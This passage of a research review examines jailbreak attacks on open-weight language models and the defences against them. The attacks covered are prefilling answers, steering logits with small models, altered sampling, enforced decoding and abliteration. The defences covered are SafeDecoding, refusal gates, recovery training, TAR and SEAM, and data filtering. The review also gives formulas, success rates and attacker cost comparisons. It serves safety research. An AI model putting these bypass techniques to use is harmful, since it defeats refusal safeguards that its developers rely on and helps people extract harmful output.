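Lu and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect. Hard problems need long solutions, which the model is more likely to refuse or leave unfinished, and the calculation then excludes those problems. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, which the model solves 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. Its normal accuracy is 50%. If the jailbroken model answers all the easy problems but only half of the hard ones, it gets 47.5 of its 75 answers right on average, or 63%. The tax is −27%, although the model hasn't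 improved on any problem.

The table above counts unanswered problems as wrong, which removes this effect. But the hybrid rule still beat the original model at level 1, by 79% to 70%. A more likely reason for that gap is that the original model scored unusually low. Nikolić's team measured the same model at 90.1% on level 1 and 77.1% on level 3. Lu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but they limited answers to 1,000 tokens and ran the models with compressed weights, either of which could have lowered the scores. Their results therefore support the claim that the steered model did about as well as the original under the same limits, which is narrower than "no jailbreak tax".

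### Accuracy lost under prefill

Struppek and colleagues tested prefills on harmless questions from MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models would have answered these questions anyway, so the test measures how much a prefill damages their answers, but not how much ability it recovers on questions they would otherwise refuse.

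Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of MATH-500. Skipping its reasoning and prefilling the answer lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points with almost every strategy. Some of the openings that worked best on harmful requests caused large drops. Accuracy fell 17.4 points when the prefill imitated system instructions, 33.9 when it introduced the answer as though it were about to follow, and 37.7 when it invented a scholarly source. The losses on GPQA Diamond were smaller, averaging 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%.

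Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The prefill that imitated gpt-oss-120b's own safety assessments left the reasoning in place, and it lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It also worked on most harmful requests, so an attacker willing to study the model can get answers without giving up much quality. The wording of the prefill must matter too, because the losses varied widely among prefills that all skipped the reasoning.

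The two Qwen3-Next models still did any reasoning they normally do. Their MATH-500 scores fell little or not at all under most prefill strategies, and rose slightly under a few. The larger drops came mainly from prefills with disrupted text, which also rarely worked on harmful requests.

### Whether mathematics predicts other fields

In these experiments, a model kept most of its ability when the attack left the question intact and let the model reason and write normally after bypassing the refusal. Accuracy fell when the attack reworded the question, skipped the reasoning or garbled the text. High temperatures and heavy subtraction of an aligned model can make text incoherent, so they probably reduce accuracy too, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

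Mathematics tests could overstate the loss on requests that mainly require recall. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark in their study that depended most on reasoning, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that depended on it least. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways. Struppek and colleagues similarly argue that skipping a model's reasoning matters less for harmful requests that depend on factual knowledge.

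Mathematics tests could also understate the loss. Every model in these tests was good at mathematics before it learned to refuse, so a jailbreak had an ability to recover. A model that learned little about a dangerous subject has no comparable ability, and a jailbreak may only make it guess. Readers can also check a solution to a mathematics problem, whereas an attacker who needs a model's help may be unable to tell a sound instruction from a plausible mistake.

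Long practical tasks are another difficulty because small losses accumulate. If a plan has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the plan is correct 36% of the time. If an attack lowered accuracy on each step by about 5%, that would fall to around 12%. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues on an agentic task, a subset of their jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful by an average of 40%, a much larger drop than Opus 4.6 had on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

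## Experiments with safer samplers, and why the attacker can switch them off

Several research teams have built samplers that make a model more likely to refuse, often by reversing the arithmetic that attacks use to steer it past a refusal. These samplers did well in many of the teams' own tests, but the defender always controlled the sampler in those tests.

### How SafeDecoding works

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, began by looking at what a jailbroken model nearly wrote. When an adversarial suffix made "Sure" by far the most likely first word for Vicuna-7B, "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top candidates. Their method raises the probability of such words in four steps:

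1. The model writes refusals to 36 harmful requests, and GPT-4 filters out any response that fails to refuse. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the expert, on the rest.
2. When a user sends a request, the sampler takes the k most probable tokens from the original model and from the expert. It increases k until the two lists share at least c tokens, and considers only those shared tokens.
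3. It gives each shared token v a new score:

P_new(v) = P_original(v) + α × [ P_expert(v) − P_original(v) ]

4. It does this for the first two tokens only, then lets the original model continue as usual.

The weight α moves the scores from the original model's at α = 0 to the expert's at α = 1. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which goes well past the expert's scores and can produce negative ones. The sampler must then either pick the token with the highest score or turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

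Suppose a reworded prompt gets the model that refuses mathematics to begin an answer 90% of the time. The expert, which has had extra refusal training, is harder to fool. With invented probabilities and α = 3:

| First token | Original | Expert | New score | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 5% |
| The | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 14% |
| I | 0.06 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 49% |
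| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 32% |

Picking the token with the highest score gives "I", and the response will probably continue as a refusal. If the token were sampled from the softmax instead, the model would still begin an answer 19% of the time.

SafeDecoding works like a logit-steering attack with the opposite aim, although it adds differences between probabilities instead of logits. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking adds the change in a small model's predictions caused by removing its safety training, while SafeDecoding adds the change caused by giving a copy of the target extra safety training. With a negative α, the same formula would favour answers over refusals.

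### Results against jailbreak prompts

Xu and colleagues tested six attacks that change the prompt. These are the success rates by keyword matching:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | With SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
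| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer templates | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Keyword matching checks for refusal phrases, so it favours this defence, which pushes the model to open with one. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then complied. However, GPT-4's harm ratings, which reflect the whole answer, also fell sharply. On a scale from 1 to 5, Vicuna's averages for the six attacks dropped from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4.

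The defence added 3% to the time per token on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to ordinary requests out of 10, Llama 2's score fell from 6.38 to 6.07 and Vicuna's from 6.70 to 6.63.

Later tests of SafeDecoding by other teams were less favourable. Gu and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR still succeeded 50% of the time and ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as part of another task, succeeded 82% of the time. Gemma-2-9B often ended its answer immediately without writing anything useful. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding lowered the average score for answer quality by 13% in their tests, compared with 3% when Xu and colleagues used the same benchmark.

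### Forcing one token

Gu and colleagues' own defence, D-STT, doesn't need an expert model. They collect 72 refusals from the model they want to protect and count how often each token comes first. The sampler then draws the first token of every answer from those frequencies, in effect prefilling one token, and the model generates the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the first token is always "I".

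The method depends on "I" being a common start to both refusals and helpful answers. After a harmful request, the model tends to continue with "cannot", while after a harmless one it can continue with "can help with that". Fixing more of the refusal makes it harder for the model to give a helpful answer. On Llama 2, fixing one token lowered answer quality by 1.5%, fixing two lowered it by 11%, and fixing four lowered it by 24%. The extra tokens made the answers little or no safer.

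The next table averages the success rates of eight prompt attacks, again judged by keyword matching.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | One forced token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 29.3% | 15.0% |

Two people read 50 responses per model that the keyword rule had classed as harmless and found none that turned harmful later. However, the defense was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. ReNeLLM still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna and 38% on Qwen2.5.

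Forcing the token added 2% to Llama 2's response time and hardly affected accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Scores on a programming benchmark fell more, from 72.0% to 63.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 58.5% to 51.8% for Gemma 2, even after a script had removed the introductory sentence that "I" produces. Gu and colleagues' description of these losses as extremely marginal fits the mathematics results but not the code results. Gemma 2's refusal rate also rose from 12.0% to 20.8% on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

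The team also tried attacks designed to beat the defence. In the stronger one, they optimised adversarial suffixes to make the model follow the forced "I" with an agreement to help. None succeeded, but the test used only 20 requests, and the team reused suffixes made on Llama 2 for the other three models.

### A small safe model that also resists prefills

Protecting the first tokens does little if the attacker has already written them. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested SafeDecoding against harmful prefills of 10 to 40 tokens and found almost no benefit. Like the original model, SafeDecoding's expert model had probably learned to refuse at the start of an answer but not to stop partway through one.

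Their alternative steers the large model with a much smaller one, TinyLlama-1.1B, which they fine-tuned to return to refusal after a harmful opening. The small model only needs to share the large model's vocabulary. Simply using it as the expert in SafeDecoding didn't work, because a large α made the large model worse at mathematics and a small α gave too little protection.

Wang and colleagues therefore change the rule according to how well the models agree. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, a technique called speculative sampling that developers normally use to save time. For each block of b tokens (seven in the main illustration), the sampler computes a match ratio:

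β = (number of drafted tokens that the combined model accepts) / b

If the combined model accepts six of seven, β is 0.86, and the request is probably harmless. If it accepts two, β is 0.29, which suggests that the small model is refusing while the large one complies. When β is high, the sampler draws mostly from tokens that both models rank highly, and falls back on the large model's choices if the large model's top tokens are missing from that list. When β is low, the sampler also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly, and gives the small model more weight. The sampler can then produce a refusal even if the large model assigns it a very low probability.

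A judge model scored the responses to prefilled harmful requests:

| Model and defence | 10-token prefill | 20-token prefill | 40-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no defence | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, speculative method | 3.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, no defence | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding | 64.5% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
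| Vicuna-7B, speculative method | 10.9% | 10.3% | 14.5% |

The method also cut the time per token by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 29% on the 13B version. On XSTest, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of needless refusals from 20.0% to 20.8%, while SafeDecoding raised it to 28.4%.

The main loss was in mathematics, where the 13B model's score on grade-school problems fell by nearly a fifth, from 32.3% to 26.5%, although the paper describes the models' usefulness as largely intact. The score is crude because it measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and the reference answer.

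### Checking the greedy answer first

Refusal-gated decoding, the 2026 method that Howard and colleagues developed, deals with refusals that disappear by chance at high temperature. It doesn't try to make the model safer than it is under greedy decoding:

1. The sampler starts writing a greedy answer and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings.
2. As soon as the text no longer fits any of them, the sampler discards it and generates a new answer at the temperature the user chose.
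3. If the text continues to fit, the sampler finishes the greedy answer and returns it.

In the first four-token example, the model that refuses mathematics began an answer 11.9% of the time at T = 2. Its greedy answer begins with "Sorry", so the gate would return that refusal every time. If the user asked for a poem and the greedy answer began with "The", the gate would discard that token, and the user would get a poem from the same distribution as without the gate.

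At T = 2, the gate raised the average share of greedy refusals that survived sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%. The improvement is clearer over ten samples per prompt, where the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the worst result because the list did not match 20% of its greedy refusals. Most of the missed refusals changed the subject or argued with the request instead of apologising.

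For prompts the model didn't refuse, the gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. A variant that also predicts refusals from the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%. The gate can make a model less helpful because it also preserves mistaken refusals. On one set of harmless prompts, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% with ordinary sampling at T = 2 and 68.5% with the gate.

Howard and colleagues also compared the gate with SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2:

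| | Ordinary sampling | SafeDecoding | Refusal gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Harmful prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 88.5% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

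SafeDecoding refused more of the harmful prompts, but it also refused many harmless ones. The comparison may be unfair to it, since the only official expert available was for the earlier Llama 3 model. The gate's gains were smaller because its purpose is narrower. It adds no protection if a model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

Other methods steer the model throughout the answer. Howard and colleagues describe one from 2026, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding. It learns a safe and an adversarial version of an added prompt and uses the contrast between them to favour safer text.

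### Why these samplers cannot protect open weights

All these defences are programs that run alongside the model. Someone who downloads the weights also chooses which programs to run, so an attacker can use a different sampler instead of having to defeat the safer one.

The argument can be put more exactly. Let A(W, D) be the attack success rate for weights W and sampler D, and let S be the set of samplers that the attacker can run. The worst case is

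max_{D ∈ S} A(W, D)

Publishing a safer sampler adds an option to S and removes none, so it can't lower this maximum. Suppose the model that refuses mathematics answers 90% of the time when an attacker fixes the opening. Making its default sampler perfectly safe would leave that 90% unchanged. To reduce it, a developer would have to change W, which a local attacker can also change.

The main experiments don't test this kind of attacker:

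- Xu and colleagues define the attack as a search for the prompt that makes a harmful answer most likely, so the attacker controls nothing else.
- Gu and colleagues describe their method as a server-side defence for companies that host models. Their specially designed attacks also work through the prompt.
- Wang and colleagues let the attacker write the opening of the answer, but their safer sampler keeps running afterwards.
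- Howard and colleagues measure ordinary sampling at high temperature, with no one trying to get around the gate.

The argument against relying on these defences for open weights is therefore that the attacker controls the program, not that the defences failed in tests. This hardly needs a separate experiment, because removing the defence leaves the original model, and the "no defence" results already show how that model behaves. A local attacker could also do better than those results by using the other decoding attacks.

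### Where the measured benefits apply

Most requests, however, don't come from attackers with custom samplers. Companies that host open-weight models or build them into products choose the sampler for their customers, and many people who run models locally probably keep the settings they were given. For all these users, losing a refusal at high temperature is a fault even when nobody intends harm. For example, a writer who asks for ten varied drafts could get a response that the model would normally withhold.

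Developers can influence those users by publishing recommended settings with the weights, as they did for most of the models that Howard and colleagues tested. But the software that runs the model has to include any expert model or refusal gate, because settings such as temperature and top-p can't add one.

| Deployment | What the user changes | Defences with relevant test results |
|---|---|---|
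| Hosted chat service | The prompt | SafeDecoding, one forced token, the speculative method |
| Hosted interface that allows prefill | The prompt and the opening of the answer | The speculative method |
| Service or product that offers high temperatures | The temperature | The refusal gate |
| Local software with its default sampler | The prompt | Any of these that the software includes, within the limits of its tests |
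| Local copy run by an attacker | Anything, including the sampler and the weights | None |

A host can also take the simpler step of refusing prefills or limiting the temperature, so these defences are most useful where customers need prefills or high temperatures. A service that offers high temperatures and faces jailbreak prompts would need more than the refusal gate, because a prompt that changes the greedy answer gets past it. The evidence for the other three defences comes mostly from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. SafeDecoding's poor results on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 suggest that a host should test any of the three on its own model first.

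## Experiments with safety trained into the weights

An attacker with a local copy of a model can discard a safer sampler more easily than safety trained into the weights. Developers can train a model to return to refusing even after a harmful answer has begun, to give harmful answers lower probability, or to resist further training. They can also keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge.

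### Training a model to turn back

People rarely write examples in which an answer begins to comply and then refuses, so Qi and colleagues made them artificially. Each example joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. For the model that refuses mathematics, the answer might read "The product is easiest to find by I can't help with mathematics." Training minimises

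α × E[ −log π(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

The first term makes a refusal more likely after the harmful opening. The length of that opening, k, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the original model's answers y′, so that the model's ordinary behaviour changes little.

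The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further with 256 of these examples, then repeated several attacks:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
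| Fine-tuning on a harmless summarising task | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The results for altered sampling are impressive because the attack kept the most unsafe of 49 outputs per request. The training also only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

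It's less clear how far the protection extends. Every prefill in the test was shorter than the longest harmful opening in training, and each was just the first words of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues didn't test other framings, such as imitated system instructions, which the FAR.AI study found often work better. Some of the gain against altered sampling may also come from the ordinary refusals that made up half of the safety training.

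Recovery training protected much less against deliberate fine-tuning, which still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much the first five tokens of an answer can change, and it cut the success of the same attack on the original model from 88.9% to 4.6%. The method only works if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it, so it could protect a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but not weights that an attacker has downloaded.

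### Putting the examples in the prompt

Later in 2024, Xue and colleagues encouraged the same change of course without training, by adding examples to the prompt. The examples worked much less well when the attacker also put an older jailbreak in the request. On Vicuna-7B, they lowered the success rate of a prefill alone from 90% to 10%, according to a judge model. With any of three older jailbreaks added, the rate was between 72% and 78%.

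The examples helped less on SorryBench, which covers a wider range of harmful requests, lowering Vicuna-7B's rate only from 68.2% to 62.9%. Increasing the number of examples from 2 to 16 generally helped. The examples caused needless refusals as much in larger models as in smaller ones.

Xue and colleagues suggested combining the examples with fine-tuning. Two methods from 2025, Wang and colleagues' speculative sampler and *Any-Depth Alignment*, also make a model return to refusing partway through an answer. Both run while the model generates text, so an attacker running the model locally can omit them, just as they can omit the examples.

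### Making harmful answers less likely

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. Zhao and colleagues did the reverse with harmful answers, a method called gradient ascent:

θ ← θ + η × ∇ [ −log P(h | x) ]

Here θ denotes the weights and η the step size. The team updated the weights of Llama-2-13B-Chat in 100 steps, using 200 pairs of harmful requests and answers. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by less than one percentage point.

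The success rate of attacks on sampling settings fell by 20 to 40 points on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, while weak-to-strong jailbreaking's fell by only 5 to 10. Since the original rates were at least 90% for attacks on sampling settings and about 99% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, both attacks still succeeded on at least half of the requests. The method doesn't teach the model what to write instead of a harmful answer. If the model sometimes wrote nonsense, the keyword rule would count that as a success for the attacker, so these figures may somewhat understate how well the defence worked.

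### Why steering is harder to stop

A defence that would seriously weaken a sampling attack can have little effect on steering. Suppose one halves the mathematics-refusing model's chance of beginning an answer, from 5% to 2.5%. An attacker who samples 20 times and needs only one answer would succeed 64% of the time without the defence and 40% with it. In the earlier steering example, the small models multiplied the odds of an answer by 729 with an exponent of 1.5. Steering of that strength would make the model begin an answer 97% of the time without the defence and 95% with it.

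Recovery training has a further difficulty with steering, which acts at every token. A prefill fixes only the opening of the answer, so the model can return to refusal at any later token. If it had a 5% chance of doing so at each token, it would return to refusal within 100 tokens 99% of the time. If steering divided the odds of returning by 81 at each token, that figure would fall to about 6%.

This assumes that the small safe model would also tend to turn back at those points. If it were only shallowly aligned, it would continue the harmful answer much as the small unsafe model does, and dividing one model's probabilities by the other's would change little. Training only the large model to recover might therefore offer some protection against steering. But a developer who trained every model in a family this way would give attackers a small safe model that matches the target better.

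Qi and colleagues tested neither steering nor enforced decoding on their retrained model, so these are predictions. Enforced decoding would probably get around recovery training in a similar way. Whenever the model began to refuse, a program like LINT could delete the refusal and search for another continuation, though it might need to intervene more often.

### Safeguards against retraining

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to keep a model safe even after someone fine-tunes it. One of them, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still tends to refuse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that users could still fine-tune a protected model on harmless economics texts. Another safeguard, SEAM, makes the training gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite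 directions, so that learning to give harmful answers damages the model's general ability.

Both safeguards assume that the attacker will train the model. A decoding attack doesn't change the weights at all, so it never triggers the damage that SEAM prepares. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both safeguards against a prefill and against abliteration, which edits the weights without further training. The table shows success rates on BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful prompts:

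| Model | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| Llama 3B with SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| Llama 3B with TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 8B | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama 8B with SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 8B with TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

The prefill had little effect on the protected 8B models, but it was weak. Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request, and such openings had an average success rate below 20% in the FAR.AI study. The full set of prefills in that study worked on at least 96.6% of requests to instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. The table therefore doesn't show that SEAM or TAR would withstand a stronger prefill attack, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that more complex prefills might work better.

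The comparison with abliteration is also uneven, because for the 8B models the team tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a success if any worked, but made only one attempt with the prefill. The extra attempts explain only part of the gap, since a single version, chosen in advance on separate prompts, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests to the 8B model with SEAM.

TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM did, but it also lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The unprotected 8B model scored 68.0%, compared with 47.4% with TAR and 63.0% with SEAM. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore reflect a less capable model. In another experiment, which used the same benchmark and 8B model as the table but a different set-up, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the table.

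*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports tests of the same two attacks on the same benchmarks and concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". If "shallow" means that safety training affects only the first few tokens, the results are weak evidence for this. Abliteration changes how the model computes every token, so its success doesn't show which part of an answer the training protects. A prefill is a better test of that, and the generic prefill mostly failed on the protected 8B models.

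Kuo and colleagues then developed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning. At each training step, it simulates abliteration and makes harmful answers from the edited model less likely. On Gemma3-1B, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% and of the generic prefill from 20% to 5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On the 8B Llama model, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning.

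*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers introduced safety measures during pretraining. Two attacks substantially increased harmful responses. One combined a malicious system prompt with a prefill, and the other removed the model's internal refusal signal. Because the first attack also used a malicious system prompt, its success can't be credited to the prefill alone. SafeLM's failure suggests that starting safety work in pretraining isn't enough to make a model resistant.

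Standard tests of tamper resistance may miss vulnerability to decoding attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) evaluates 21 open-weight models under nine attacks, but it defines tampering as a change to a model's weights or internal representations. Decoding attacks change neither, so a model could do well on such a benchmark and still answer harmful requests after a simple prefill.

### Refusing and not knowing

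All these defences try to stop a model from giving an answer it may still be able to produce, rather than removing the knowledge behind the answer. Suppose one model refuses mathematics and another has never learned to multiply. If an attacker fixes the opening of the answer as "17 × 24 is", the first model may write 408, while the second, if it guesses evenly among the three-digit numbers, will be right about once in 900 tries. A judge that checks only for compliance would count the attack as successful on both models.

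O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of potentially dangerous biology by removing text about it before pretraining. Their simplest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A second version, used in the last stage of pretraining, passed flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as safe. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

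The test of dangerous knowledge used biology questions related to biological threats but not hazardous in themselves. The filtered models scored near chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They kept much of their protection through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material, suppressed the same knowledge at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the effect. Those articles were not about biological threats, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge that circuit breaking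 seemed to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with example questions in the prompt, adversarial text, changes to internal activations, and fine-tuning, but didn't test decoding attacks. The models had no formal instruction tuning, so the experiments measured knowledge rather than refusal, and a prefill would have had no refusal to bypass.

Data filtering is nevertheless likely to limit what decoding attacks can extract. Altered sampling, prefills and enforced decoding can draw only on what the model has learned and what the attacker supplies. Emulated disalignment would gain little if both the base and aligned models were trained on filtered data. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking could bring in knowledge from a small unsafe model, but the attacker could then ask that model directly.

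A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with the question. An attacker who can find the passage can also read it, so the added risk depends on what the model does with the information.

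Filtering is also poorly suited to requests that don't depend on specialised facts, such as the requests for persuasive, abusive or false writing in the LINT experiments. A model can learn to write such text from ordinary prose, and a developer couldn't filter all ordinary prose out of the training data without ruining the model.

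## Cost comparisons and field observation: what these attacks add to fine-tuning

A person who can replace a model's sampler usually has its weights too. They can fine-tune the model, abliterate it, or download a copy that someone else has altered. Decoding attacks therefore add to the danger only where they produce better answers than these alternatives, or where people who couldn't use the alternatives can use them.

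### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They assess it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
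2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete. They provisionally judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers and defenders already had such tools. They also provisionally judged that open models added a lot to the risk from fake intimate images, partly because non-experts can easily use a specialised model once someone releases it.

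The fourth step depends on the baseline. A prefill on a local copy of a model may add a great deal compared with a hosted service that filters the same model's outputs, but it may add nothing compared with an abliterated copy. The first comparison is relevant to whether to release the weights, and the second to whether decoding attacks make released weights more dangerous than they already were.

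For one person and one request, the second comparison can be written as

gain = max(0, v_decoding − v_alternative)

where each v is the value of the answer minus the cost of getting it, and the alternative is the best one available, including giving up. Suppose a student values a correct answer from the model that refuses mathematics at 10 units of effort. A prefill costs 1 unit and works 90% of the time, so it is worth 8. Downloading an altered copy costs 2 units and works 95% of the time, so it is worth 7.5. The prefill adds only 0.5. If no altered copy existed and the student couldn't make one, the alternative would be giving up, worth 0, and the prefill would add the full 8.

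### What the alternatives cost

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes little data. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Abliteration doesn't need harmful answers to train on. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that the method takes a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor.

The developer of a newer form of abliteration claimed that the original technique increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and got mixed results. Each model was tested on 972 prompts. After the original kind of edit, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. After the newer kind, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Each search stopped after 100 automated trials, so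 a longer search might have removed more refusals.

| Method | Needed before the first answer | Extra cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | A download | None |
| Abliteration | A few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, for models up to 32B | None |
| Fine-tuning | About 100 harmful examples and a training run | None |
| Prefill | An opening that suits the request | Several tries, if the first fails |
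| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | A small unsafe model and a small safe one | About 20% more computation for a 70B target and two 7B models |

The last figure comes from Zhao and colleagues. Fine-tuning and abliteration have a one-off cost, whereas steering costs more with every answer.

### How many altered models circulate

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of altering one themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys a large model-sharing site from January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It also lists 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Compression lets people run the models on consumer hardware. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool that automates removing the safety training appeared in late 2025.

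These figures count entries on the site, which may include several copies of the same weights. A language model sorted the entries, and the team didn't check its decisions against human labels.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), reports 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or about 1.7%. New altered models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, but the average is a poor guide to typical use because one entry accounts for 20 million. That entry has the name of an ordinary base model, which had no safety training to remove, so the count probably includes some models that nobody altered.

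10a Labs cites a survey of 8,608 altered models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average. Altered models are easy to get, even for someone without suitable hardware. One company sells access to one for $0.20 per million input tokens.

### Success rates compared

Zhao and colleagues compared weak-to-strong jailbreaking, a logit-steering attack, with fine-tuning the target model itself. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, steering succeeded on 99.4% of AdvBench requests and fine-tuning on 93.7%. On MaliciousInstruct, the rates were 99% and 98%. Across three 13B models and both sets of requests, steering had the higher harm score in five of six comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.96.

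This is weak evidence that steering is the better method. The team's fine-tuned 7B model reached 96.5% on AdvBench, more than the fine-tuned 13B model, so the 13B result may reflect one training run rather than the limit of fine-tuning. Steering also used an exponent above 1, a boost that the fine-tuned 13B model didn't have. All the success rates also depend on the keyword rule.

FAR.AI's study of prefills included abliterated copies of three models. The team gave each copy five tries at every ClearHarm request, with no prefill.

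| Model | Best prefill strategy, 5 tries | Any prefill strategy, 115 tries | Abliterated copy, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped for prefills | 92.2% | 100% | 98.3% |
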